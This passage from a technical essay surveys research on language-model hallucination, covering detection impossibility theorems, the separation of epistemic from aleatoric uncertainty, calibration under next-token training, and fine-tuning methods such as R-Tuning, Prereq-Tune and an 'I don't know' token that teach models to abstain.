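For example, suppose the statements are whole numbers and world $i$ consists of the multiples of $i$. If the opponent picks world 2, the even numbers are true. A model that outputs the multiples of 4 doesn't hallucinate, although it never outputs 2 or 6. A model that outputs the multiples of 3 does hallucinate, because 3 and 9 are false, even though 6 and 12 are true.

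Karbasi and colleagues write that no detector exists for this list of worlds, but this appears to be wrong. The smallest true number identifies the world, and the opponent must eventually reveal it. A detector can therefore take $i$ to be the smallest number seen so far and compare the model's outputs with the multiples of $i$.

A different list defeats every detector. It has one world in which every number is true and, for each number $n$, a world in which only $n$ is false. Suppose the model outputs every number. The opponent reveals numbers in order but holds back 1. If 1 is false, the model hallucinates, so a working detector must eventually raise an alarm. As soon as it does, the opponent reveals 1 and holds back another number that hasn't appeared yet, until the detector raises another alarm. If this continues forever, every number appears, so the model never hallucinated, yet the detector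 has raised infinitely many false alarms.

The detector fails because it can't distinguish a false statement from a true one that hasn't appeared yet. The invented chronicle entry about Su Shi poses the same problem.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector exists for a list of worlds exactly when a learner could identify its world from true statements alone. Under a 1980 theorem by Dana Angluin, the condition for this is that each world has a finite set of true statements that rules out every smaller world contained within it. In the list above, the world where all numbers are true has no such set, because any finite set of numbers is also true in a smaller world that lacks some other number.

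Producing true statements is easier than judging whether someone else's are true. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any countable list of possible worlds, each with infinitely many true statements, a learner can eventually produce only true statements it hasn't seen before. In the example, the learner can always name a number larger than any it has seen. Once it has seen a number larger than the missing one, it will never name the missing one, even though it still doesn't know which number that is.

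#### Adding labelled false statements

If the detector is also given false statements labelled as false, detection becomes possible for every countable list of worlds. The detector classifies the model as truthful until it finds a statement labelled false that the model would output. Karbasi and colleagues see this result as theoretical support for training with human feedback.

But in this version of the game, every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label, so the detector can wait for the label on each falsehood and never has to generalise. If the labels covered only obscure chess players, they wouldn't help the detector choose between two worlds that differ only in their facts about Murut funerals. So the theorem shows that labels can help, but not that labels on some subjects are enough to detect falsehoods about others.

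#### How far the result applies

Karbasi and colleagues analyse a greatly simplified game. The model has no prompts, its output is just a set of statements, and the detector has unlimited time and computing power. All the revealed statements are true. They argue that if detection is impossible under such favourable conditions, real detection looks even harder. This is reasonable for the clean data and unlimited time, but other assumptions make the detector's task harder than it is in practice. One false statement among infinitely many true ones counts as hallucination, and the detector has to succeed whichever world and order the opponent chooses. Karbasi and colleagues say a random order would give similar results, and they suggest studying detectors that only have to notice when hallucinations are frequent.

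The detector also receives only the statements the model can output, not the probabilities or internal activations that might reveal unfamiliarity. It has to identify false statements, whereas expressing uncertainty only requires detecting a lack of knowledge. For example, a model whose training data never gave the number of gong strokes could truthfully answer that it doesn't know, even if it couldn't determine whether "seven" is wrong.

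Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, prove a related result for random samples instead of an order chosen by an opponent. Their statements are points on a line, and the learner must choose between a model that generates points from the left half and one that generates points from the right. Every point in one half is true, but only scattered points in the other half are. Half the training examples come from each side. If there are enough scattered points, the sample will probably contain no repeats, so the two sides look alike. The learner therefore picks the wrong model more than a third of the time, and that model's outputs are almost all false.

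Language contains a similar contrast. Almost any fluent greeting is acceptable, but only one in 365 fluent sentences giving a person's birthday is true. A learner can't tell which kind of subject it is seeing from correct examples alone if each appears only once. Wu and colleagues conclude that a learner needs some prior assumptions about the facts. They also note that a learner free to choose any model can avoid hallucination by repeating its training examples, but it would then produce nothing new.

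### Telling ignorance from chance

A model that expresses uncertainty also needs to distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. A 50% probability of heads can reflect evidence that the coin is fair, or evidence that it is heavily biased in an unknown direction. The prediction for the next toss would be equally good on average in either case, so a training procedure that scores predictions one at a time can't distinguish the two.

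An obvious remedy is to have the model report a second quantity, its uncertainty about its own probability. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show why training a model to do this can fail. They study classifiers that output a spread of possible probabilities, $Q$, instead of a single probability, $\theta$. Several published methods train such classifiers by averaging the ordinary loss over the spread:

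$$L_2(Q, y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\,[L_1(\theta, y)].$$

Suppose a learner thinks a coin is equally likely to land heads 20% or 80% of the time, and honestly reports this. Its logarithmic loss on a toss, averaged over the two probabilities, is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.2 + \ln 0.8) \approx 0.92$. If it falsely claims to be certain that the coin is fair, its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The false claim has the lower loss whichever way the coin lands. With this kind of loss, the average over a spread of probabilities is never lower than the loss at their average, so training pushes the learner to report a single probability. After three heads in four tosses, the learner with the lowest loss claims to be certain that the probability of heads is exactly 75%, just as it would after 3,000 heads in 4,000 tosses.

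Adding a penalty for departing from a prior belief can prevent this collapse, but the reported uncertainty then depends partly on the developer's choice of prior. Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a lack of anything to learn from. Coin tosses provide evidence about the coin's true probability of landing heads, but a learner's ignorance has no corresponding true value, because it is a property of the learner, not the coin.

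#### Two answers to the same question

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, avoid this difficulty by changing the training data. They collect two independent answers to each question and train a model to predict both, letting it see the first answer before it predicts the second. A student who knows the material gains nothing by looking at a classmate's answer. Likewise, if seeing the first answer improves the model's prediction of the second, the model must have lacked some knowledge relevant to the question.

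A model might give equal probability to a question's two possible answers, A and B. If the question has a fixed answer that the model doesn't know, two informed people will both say A or both say B. If each person's answer is a matter of chance, such as the result of a fresh coin toss, all four pairs of answers are equally likely. Many questions lie between these cases. For example, 80% of people might choose the same answer, without the model knowing which.

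| What the model faces | AA | AB | BA | BB | Probability that the first answer is A | Probability that the second is A if the first was A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed answer it doesn't know | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Pure chance | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| An 80/20 split in an unknown direction | 34% | 16% | 16% | 34% | 50% | 68% |

The probability that the first answer is A is the same in every row, which is why single answers can't reveal the difference. The last column shows how much the model benefits from seeing an answer. Johnson and colleagues convert this into a measure of epistemic uncertainty about an answer $y$:

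$$V(y) = \hat{p}(y)\,\bigl[\hat{p}(y \text{ second} \mid y \text{ first}) - \hat{p}(y)\bigr].$$

This gives $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$ for the unknown fixed answer, zero for pure chance and 0.09 for the 80/20 split. The square roots, 0.5, 0 and 0.3, are the distances between the model's estimate of 50% and the true probability in each case. Johnson and colleagues prove that whenever a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, $V$ equals the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true one, taken over all the questions that the model can't tell apart.

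For Kalai's birthday, a model might start by giving each date a probability of 1/365. After seeing one acquaintance's answer, it would expect a second acquaintance to give the same date. If people were naming French cities instead, one person's answer of "Paris" would barely change a well-informed model's prediction of the next person's answer.

The two answers must come from people or other sources that know the subject. Two samples from the model can't replace them, because an ignorant model that picks A or B at random produces all four pairs of answers equally often, just as a coin does. Disagreement between samples reveals ignorance only if we already know the question has a single answer. The sources must also be independent. If one website copies its answer from another, the pairs will match even when the answer is a matter of chance, and the model will learn to overestimate its ignorance.

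Johnson and colleagues report that, on a set of ambiguous images, the method estimated how much a model didn't know more accurately than existing techniques did. They also report that it worked on a synthetic language task and on navigation in a simulated grid, where it reliably detected false statements and unsafe actions even though the training data contained neither. This is compatible with the impossibility result of Karbasi and colleagues, because the guarantee for pairs holds on average and doesn't cover every possible world. But these settings are small and controlled, and large web collections don't come arranged in independent pairs.

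The result weakens the claim that a model must see expressions of doubt about each subject. A model trained on the paired data can estimate how much it is missing, even though nobody in that data says "I don't know". But the guarantee covers only questions from the same distribution as the training questions, and it holds on average over questions the model treats alike. A singleton fact has no second mention to pair with the first, so the model would have to learn to estimate its ignorance from other facts and apply that to the singleton. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this will work on a subject with few or no pairs.

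### Where next-word training produces calibration

The singleton bound is only a problem for models whose $\delta$ is small, so it matters whether pretraining really makes them calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect this. Let $T$ be the set of statements above the cutoff. Multiply the probability of every statement in $T$ by a factor $s$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At $s = 1$, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of the loss is

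$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat{p}(T) - p(T),$$

and the size of this slope is $\delta$. If a model puts 60% of its probability on statements that make up 50% of the text, the slope is 0.1, and lowering those probabilities slightly reduces the loss. Training keeps finding such improvements until $\delta$ is close to zero, provided that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. Kalai and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that minimising various kinds of loss leads to calibration.

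Calibration in this sense requires very little knowledge. A model that gives every possible statement the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero. The argument also concerns the text as a whole, and it gives much less reason to expect calibration on a rare subject. For a single subject, the slope is the subject's share of the text multiplied by the gap within that subject. A gap of 70 percentage points gives a slope of 0.35 for a subject that makes up half the text, but only 0.0000007 for one that makes up a millionth of it. Correcting overconfidence on the rare subject would therefore reduce the training loss very little.

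The model must also be able to distinguish the rare subject from others. Johnson and colleagues point out that a model can ignore part of a question and still be calibrated, as long as its probabilities are right on average over the questions it treats alike. This is how the model in the earlier example could give every answer with 90% confidence and have an ECE of zero, although it was right only 20% of the time on local customs. To be better calibrated on those customs, it would have to distinguish them from familiar subjects, and learning to do so would reduce the loss only slightly.

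We should therefore expect pretrained models to be calibrated on subjects that make up a large part of their training text, but we have much less reason to expect this on rare subjects. Pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, which is consistent with this view but provides little evidence about rare subjects.

### Whether hallucination can become negligible

Some claims that hallucination is inevitable rest on a diagonal argument, a technique from the theory of computation, rather than on calibration or rare facts. A 2024 paper by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli takes this approach. Every language model is a computer program, and one can in principle list all computer programs. One can then define a set of correct answers that disagrees with each program in the list on infinitely many inputs. Any model judged against those answers will hallucinate infinitely often, whatever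 its training data.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this result but reject its practical importance, because an infinite set of inputs can have a very small total probability. Suppose a user asks question number $i$ with probability $(1/2)^i$, counting from 1. A model that fails on every question after the 20th fails on infinitely many questions, but the chance that a user asks one of them is less than one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, a suitable learner can make the probability of hallucination as small as we like.

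Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises the answers to short questions and returns an empty string for any question it hasn't seen. It works because a large enough training set will contain almost every question anyone is likely to ask. With an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, the proof's formula requires more than $10^{30}$ training examples, compared with the roughly $4 \times 10^{12}$ tokens used to train OLMo-2. Suzuki and colleagues want to show that hallucinations in practice result from the data or the training method, and not from a fundamental limit on what computers can do. They don't propose the program as a practical method.

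This result is consistent with the singleton bound. As a training set grows while the range of questions stays the same, the share of questions it doesn't cover shrinks towards zero, and so does the lower limit on errors. But both may shrink very slowly. Suppose facts follow a power law, with the $r$-th most common fact appearing at a frequency proportional to $r^{-a}$, where $a$ is greater than 1. The uncovered share then falls roughly in proportion to $N^{-(1 - 1/a)}$, where $N$ is the size of the training set. Halving that share takes about four times as much text if $a$ is 2, and about 32 times as much if $a$ is 1.25.

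"Negligible" also describes the probability of an error averaged over all the questions users ask. If one question in 100,000 is about Murut funerals, a model that gets every one of them wrong adds only 0.001 percentage points to its overall hallucination rate. Developers could reduce that rate to almost nothing while the model still invented answers about every custom that few people ask about.

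## Fine-tuning a model on questions it gets wrong

Language models contain no record of which questions their training text answered, so developers have to test a model to find out which questions it gets wrong. They can then fine-tune it to express uncertainty on those questions. Researchers turned to this method because ordinary fine-tuning can make hallucination worse.

### Demonstrators who know more than the model

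Ordinary fine-tuning on answers that people have written is a form of what machine learning researchers call behaviour cloning. In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021), Leo Gao argued that it goes wrong whenever the person and the model know different things. Let $x$ be what the person writes and $h$ be something that the person knows but the model doesn't. A model that imitates people as well as it can will write $x$ with probability

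$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

This is equivalent to guessing a value for $h$ and then writing what someone who knew that value would write. Suppose a training question asks when John Estes was born, and the person who writes the answer knows it was 1987. A model that has never come across Estes learns to answer such questions by picking a plausible year and stating it as confidently as the person did, so its answer doesn't show that the year is a guess.

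If the demonstrators know less than the model, the model learns needless caution instead. For example, a model that is better at mental arithmetic than its demonstrators will still copy their habit of using a calculator.

John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, made a similar argument about chatbots in an April 2023 lecture at Berkeley, which Berkeley News released as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, he compared two training questions. If a model has already learned that *Star Wars* is science fiction, an example asking for the film's genre only teaches it to give answers it has learned. If its training text never mentioned *Solo*, an example asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film teaches it to answer without having the information. The people who write the examples usually can't tell which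 of the two they are teaching.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explained that a model that doesn't know the answer to a training question may just memorise the answer, which does little harm. But developers want models to generalise from their examples, and a model that generalises from this one learns to make things up. Adding examples of "I don't know" is hard, Goldberg wrote, because people who can't see what a model knows can only train it to decline certain kinds of question, such as questions about people. He called this a very weak proxy for abstaining when the answer is unknown. Both he and Schulman concluded that developers need reinforcement learning to teach a model when to abstain.

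The same mismatch arises when another model writes the training answers. In 2023 many developers were fine-tuning small public models on ChatGPT's answers. Schulman predicted that this would make the small models hallucinate more, and Goldberg added that they might also learn to decline questions they could answer, because ChatGPT had declined them.

One reader of Goldberg's note objected by pointing to a chart in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The chart shows less hallucination after fine-tuning on written answers than either before it or after reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model. The chart doesn't settle the matter, because fine-tuning could reduce hallucination overall even if some of its examples increase it.

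The second objection was that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters also teaches it the fact, so the model isn't learning to guess. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They varied the share of fine-tuning questions whose answers the model didn't already know. The model learned these answers more slowly than the ones that agreed with its existing knowledge, and as it learned them, it hallucinated more. So even when fine-tuning teaches a model new facts, it can still make the model hallucinate more. Stopping early should limit this, because the model learns the unfamiliar examples last.

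### Testing the model before training it

The usual remedy is to find out what the model knows before labelling the examples. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, do this in four steps:

1. Ask the pretrained model every question in a training set.
2. Compare each of its answers with the correct one.
3. Write the correct answer as the training example, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
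4. Fine-tune the model on these examples.

Another version replaces the answers to failed questions with "I don't know". *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), which describes R-Tuning as broadly adopted, uses refusals of this kind. Here is how both versions would label five questions for an imaginary model:

| Question | Correct answer | Model's answer | First version | Second version |
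|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Dante born? | Florence | Florence | Florence. I am sure. | Florence |
| When was John Estes born? | 1987 | 1979 | 1987. I am unsure. | I don't know |
| What is the spin-off film about Han Solo called? | Solo | Rogue One | Solo. I am unsure. | I don't know |
| What nationality was a certain obscure poet? | Italian | Italian, guessed from her name | Italian. I am sure. | Italian |
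| Which city is the Chrysler Building in? | New York City | NYC | New York City. I am unsure. | I don't know |

The labels on the first three questions are right. The fourth label teaches the model to be sure of a guess. A grader that only compares spelling would produce the fifth label, which teaches the model to doubt something it knows.

#### Results on trained and untrained subjects

Zhang and colleagues tested the first version on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They trained on half of the subject areas in each set and kept the other half for testing. After the model answered a question, they asked it whether it was sure. They then combined the probability of "sure" with the probability of the answer to get a confidence score.

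They then ranked the answers by confidence and computed the average precision, which is high when right answers rank above wrong ones. Suppose a model gives two right answers and two wrong ones. If the right ones rank first and second, the average precision is 100%. If they rank third and fourth, it is the average of 1/3 and 2/4, or about 42%. The table compares R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions:

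| Test and model | R-Tuning, trained subjects | Ordinary, trained subjects | R-Tuning, untrained subjects | Ordinary, untrained subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA 3B | 93.2% | 92.9% | 69.4% | 68.4% |
| ParaRel, LLaMA 7B | 93.6% | 93.3% | 74.6% | 78.1% |
| ParaRel, LLaMA 13B | 94.4% | 94.0% | 77.3% | 64.1% |
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA 3B | 25.0% | 24.2% | 24.8% | 26.1% |
| MMLU, LLaMA 7B | 59.1% | 58.2% | 68.7% | 66.4% |
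| MMLU, LLaMA 13B | 68.9% | 51.9% | 77.4% | 67.4% |

On untrained subjects, R-Tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning in four comparisons out of six. One of the two losses was with the smallest model, which scored about 25% on MMLU, roughly what random guessing among four options would give, so it had little knowledge to be sure or unsure about. The three large gains all came from the 13B model. In two of them, ordinary fine-tuning had left the 13B model with a lower score than the 7B model, so part of the gain may come from an unusually poor baseline. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so it is an imperfect measure of how well the model recognises what it doesn't know.

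Zhang and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of five question sets and tested them on a sixth. R-Tuning again ranked answers better than ordinary fine-tuning did, and they concluded that abstention is a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task. The result on the sixth set is some evidence for this, but its questions were still in a familiar format.

Models trained with R-Tuning refused between 87% and 99% of questions that have no answer because they contradict common sense or mention invented concepts. Ordinarily fine-tuned models refused between 1% and 35%, even though their prompt told them they could refuse. However, these tests contain no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

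#### Labels without an answer key

A variant of R-Tuning doesn't need correct answers to decide which questions to label "unsure". Zhang and colleagues asked a model each question ten times and measured how much its answers varied, using the entropy

$$u = -\sum_j p(a_j)\ln p(a_j),$$

where $p(a_j)$ is the share of the ten attempts that gave answer $a_j$. If all ten answers agree, $u$ is zero. If the model gives ten different birth years, $u$ is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. They labelled the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure" and the rest "sure".

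On the untrained ParaRel subjects, this variant raised average precision by 2 to 4 points over the standard version for all three models, but on MMLU it lowered precision more often than it raised it. One weakness is that some wrong answers are consistent. A model that always names the same big city as a basketball player's birthplace would learn to express certainty about that answer. Labelling a fixed half of the questions "unsure" is also arbitrary, since a model may answer far more or far fewer than half of them correctly.

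### What a model falls back on

If R-Tuning does teach a general skill, an example about John Estes must somehow affect an answer about a gong. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang and colleagues (2024) propose a mechanism in which a model responds to an unfamiliar question with the kind of answer that fine-tuning taught it to give to other unfamiliar questions.

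A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose the fine-tuning data contains $m$ questions so unfamiliar that the model can't usefully tell them apart. It has to give all of them the same distribution of answers, $q$. Fine-tuning lowers the average loss on their labels $y_1, \dots, y_m$,

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log q(y_i),$$

and this is lowest when $q(y)$ equals the share of the $m$ questions with label $y$. If the labels are real birth years, the model learns to name a random plausible year. If they are all "I don't know", it learns to say that. And if a grader has left 20% of them with real answers because the model guessed correctly, the model learns to guess 20% of the time.

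The same arithmetic made admissions of ignorance in ordinary text unhelpful, but in fine-tuning the developer pairs the abstentions with the questions that this particular model gets wrong. The model can therefore abstain on nearly all of its unfamiliar questions and still answer the familiar ones.

Kang and colleagues tested the proposal in controlled experiments on trivia and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The models' wrong answers tended to resemble the responses in the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. Changing those responses changed the models' answers to unfamiliar test questions, and when the researchers labelled the examples "I don't know", the models became more likely to give that answer.

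This is the strongest case against the idea that a model needs examples from each subject to learn to express uncertainty about it. On this account, fine-tuning gives the model a default response to unfamiliar questions in general, including those on subjects missing from its training, whereas the pessimistic argument assumes it has learned nothing about how to behave on those subjects. Developers can change the default by fine-tuning on questions about any subjects the model doesn't know. They can't avoid setting one, because any unfamiliar example with a confident answer teaches the model to guess.

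It also explains a difference between the two versions of R-Tuning. The version that keeps the correct answer and adds "I am unsure" still trains the model to give birth years for people it doesn't know, so the model will probably keep inventing years, although it may flag them as doubtful. The version that replaces the answer doesn't train the model to give those years.

The default applies to the gong only if the model processes that question the way it processed the unfamiliar questions in training. Zhang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it does. They measured the perplexity of the questions that models got right and wrong. For LLaMA 13B on MMLU, the average was 22 for questions it got right and 81 for questions it got wrong. On ParaRel the averages were 43 and 49, and for two of the fifteen combinations of model and question set, the failed questions had lower perplexity.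 Perplexity is a crude measure, though, and a model's internal activations may separate the two groups better.

Kang and colleagues also trained and tested models on the same kinds of question. A trivia set covers many subjects, so their experiments show that a model doesn't need an example of each unfamiliar fact. They provide less evidence about a subject missing from the examples altogether.

### Creating ignorance on purpose

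The questions a model gets wrong don't reliably show what it doesn't know, so some researchers control its knowledge directly. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) do this with invented facts in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*. Their method, Prereq-Tune, uses small sets of extra parameters that a developer can attach to a model, train separately and remove.

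In the first stage, the developer trains one such attachment on statements about invented people, paraphrasing each statement several times so that the model learns the fact and not just the sentence. In the second stage, the developer freezes this knowledge attachment and trains another, the skill attachment, to perform a task such as writing biographies of these people. The model never has to guess during the second stage, because the first has already supplied every fact it needs. The developer then removes the knowledge attachment and keeps the other. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original parameters, training uses

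$$\theta_0 + \Delta\theta_{\text{know}} + \Delta\theta_{\text{skill}},$$

and the finished model uses $\theta_0 + \Delta\theta_{\text{skill}}$.

To make the second attachment depend more heavily on what the model knows, the developer trains several knowledge attachments that contain different facts about the same invented person, Avery Linwood. The correct biography gives only her year of birth when one is attached, and only her birthplace when another is. Because the request is the same, the model can get both right only by using the facts it has at that moment.

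To teach abstention, the developer varies the number of paraphrases of each fact. A fact that appears in many versions becomes familiar to the model. One that appears in few or none stays unfamiliar, and the developer changes the answers that depend on it to "I don't know". The facts must be invented, because the model might have learned real ones in pretraining. Lucky guesses and formatting errors like those in the five-question table don't affect the labels, because the labels depend on what the developer taught the model, not on how it answered.

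Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues report that the model relied on its real pretrained knowledge once they removed the invented facts, and that it was more accurate than models trained with competing methods on biographies, medical summaries and short questions. A habit learned entirely on fictional people can therefore affect answers about real ones, which is useful evidence for a general rule, although a model can become more accurate without learning to abstain. Varying the number of paraphrases also reproduces, on a small scale, the difference between a fact that appears once in the training text and one that is repeated. It doesn't reproduce how a Murut custom differs from better-known ones, because the invented people are modelled on Wikipedia biographies.

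#### A token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, don't use questions at all. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary that stands for "I don't know", then continue pretraining on ordinary text. If the model's top prediction is wrong, part of the training target moves from the token that really came next to the new one. The share that moves is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\hat{p}(\text{correct token})}{\max_i \hat{p}(i)}\right).$$

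Suppose a model gives "Germany" a probability of 40% and "France" 10%, and the next word in the text is "France". Then $\lambda$ is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.25)$, or 0.375, so the target is 62.5% "France" and 37.5% "I don't know". When the top prediction is right, $\lambda$ is zero and an extra penalty discourages the new "I don't know" token.

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in this way on a billion tokens. They then tested it on PopQA, the Wikidata questions that include many obscure subjects, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, after rewriting both as sentences to complete. In these results, precision is the share of attempted answers that are right, and recall is the share of all questions answered correctly:

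| Test | Original model, both measures | Precision with the token | Recall with the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 72.5% | 52.0% |
| PopQA | 35.5% | 78.1% | 20.5% |

On TriviaQA the model lost no correct answers overall. On PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, it attempted only about 26% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 64.5% of all questions to about 6%. But over-abstention was severe, and it gave 42% fewer correct answers. Two simpler methods that left the model unchanged, a cutoff on its answer probability and a check for agreement among repeated samples, had almost the same recall but lower precision, at 64.6% and 68.7%. Recall collapsed in the two smallest models tested, which had 70 and 160 million parameters.

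The formula measures how strongly the model preferred a wrong token to the right one, not how uncertain it was. If a model gave every day of the year the same probability for Kalai's birthday, the correct date would be tied for first place, and $\lambda$ would be zero. A model's guesses are never spread so evenly in practice, but a model whose predictions are nearly flat gets only a weak push towards "I don't know", while one that is confidently wrong gets a strong one. The method also can't distinguish ignorance from a different choice of wording, because a model that expects "It's Paris" when the text says "Paris" has made an error by this measure.

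Even so, it removes much of the practical problem, because every position in the training text becomes a question with a known answer, and nobody has to write the questions. Rare facts in the text, including those that appear only once, also provide examples, but the model still has to generalise to subjects the text never mentions.

Developers can also limit a model's knowledge during pretraining. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced most names of people, places and other entities in the training text with placeholders. The resulting models could recall almost no facts. When they had to answer from retrieved documents, they abstained more often than ordinary models (19% compared with 11% on one test) and answered more accurately. This approach helps when the model has a document to consult, but not when it must rely on memory.

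### Mislabelled examples near the boundary

A model half-remembers many facts, and these are the ones a single test is most likely to misclassify as known or unknown. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) calls them the gray zone and argues that training on their labels teaches a model contradictory lessons.

To locate the gray zone, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer will be right. They fitted it to 10,000 TriviaQA questions with known answers. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector of activations for a question, the probe's boundary consists of the points where $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b = 0$, and a question's signed distance from it is

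$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}.$$

A large positive distance from the probe's boundary predicts a right answer, and a large negative distance predicts a wrong one. An and colleagues applied the probe to the remaining training questions and kept the 25% furthest from the boundary on either side. They fine-tuned the model to answer the questions on the positive side and to say "I don't know" to those on the negative side.

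They tested the result on TriviaQA and on three question sets they hadn't used for training. Natural Questions contains search-engine queries, SciQ contains science exam questions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-4. Their main score combines how well a model answers the questions it originally got right with how well it abstains on the others. The table compares this score across three approaches. The first only prompts the model to abstain when uncertain, and the probe in the third uses activations from before the model starts its answer.

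| Model and method | TriviaQA (trained) | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompting | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, gray zone removed | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompting | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, gray zone removed | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

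Removing the gray zone improved on R-Tuning everywhere, though for Qwen3 the gains on SciQ and SimpleQA were less than a point. The comparison between R-Tuning and prompting is better evidence about transfer. R-Tuning beat prompting by 26 and 12 points on the questions it trained on. On Natural Questions, it gained nothing for Llama 3 and lost a point for Qwen3. Its one large gain on an untrained set was for Llama 3 on SciQ, where the prompted model hardly ever abstained correctly.

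On Natural Questions, fine-tuning changed how readily Llama 3 abstained more than how well it chose when to abstain. Its score for abstention rose from 56 to 78, while its score for answering known questions fell from 61 to 47.

A high abstention score on SimpleQA can also be misleading. Llama 3 scored 96 for abstention after R-Tuning, but a model that could answer only 5% of the questions could score 97 by abstaining on all of them. Llama 3's score for answering known questions was only 15, and removing the gray zone raised it to 18. The training had taught these models to treat SimpleQA questions as hard without teaching them to identify the few they could answer.

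Discarding three-quarters of the examples may also leave out the facts on which users most need a model to express degrees of doubt. Facts that a model has read only a few times plausibly fall in the gray zone, and a model trained only on the clearest cases gets no direct training on them.

### Tracing abstention to training examples

The methods so far add examples of abstention. One can also ask which of the examples already in a model's fine-tuning data make it abstain or answer, and whether they concern the same subjects as the questions it later receives. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied this in four open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. For each training example $z$, they estimated an influence score

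$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the loss on the example, and $f$ is the average log-probability that the model gives to suitable abstentions on 300 separate questions. The negative gradient $-\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the direction in which extra training on the example would move the model's parameters. $H^{-1}$ adjusts this movement for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters, and $\nabla f$ converts the result into a change in $f$.

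One high-scoring example is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, followed by a refusal to provide one for a fictional character. A low-scoring example is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", followed by a fluent comparison.

Luo and colleagues tested the top-scoring 2.5% of the examples and the bottom 2.5% separately. Deleting either group or doubling its weight had weak and inconsistent effects on abstention, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the answers had much larger effects. Replacing them with abstentions made the retrained models abstain more often on unanswerable questions, and replacing them with attempts to answer made the models abstain less. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect. Abstention therefore didn't depend on a few irreplaceable examples, but changing the answers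 in 2.5% of the examples was enough to shift it.

The influential examples didn't have to match the 300 questions in subject. One of those questions asks how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world, which is unrelated to Alice or music. This supports the reply to the pessimistic argument. But the kind of question did matter. The 300 questions mostly had no known answer or a false premise, and abstention rose most on test questions of these two kinds. It rose much less on questions that were subjective or left out necessary context. The models had learned to abstain on certain kinds of questions across topics, but not whenever they couldn't answer reliably.

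These are also questions that nobody can answer, or should answer as asked. Even a perfectly informed model would abstain on them, and it could learn to do so from ordinary text, because people often write that the future is unknown. The number of gong strokes at a Murut funeral is different because some people know it, but the model lacks that information. Luo and colleagues also rewrote answers without checking whether the model could already answer correctly, so their results concern how training spreads a habit of abstaining, not how closely that habit matches gaps in the model's knowledge.

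### Questions with known answers

R-Tuning can label a failure only if someone has supplied both the question and its answer. Removing the gray zone requires thousands of these pairs to train the probe. Trivia sets and exams provide many such pairs, but only about facts that people thought worth asking about. The failures they reveal are probably mostly rare facts within well-covered subjects, such as an obscure actor's birthplace. Training on these failures teaches a model to abstain on unfamiliar trivia, but this may not carry over to questions about unfamiliar customs.

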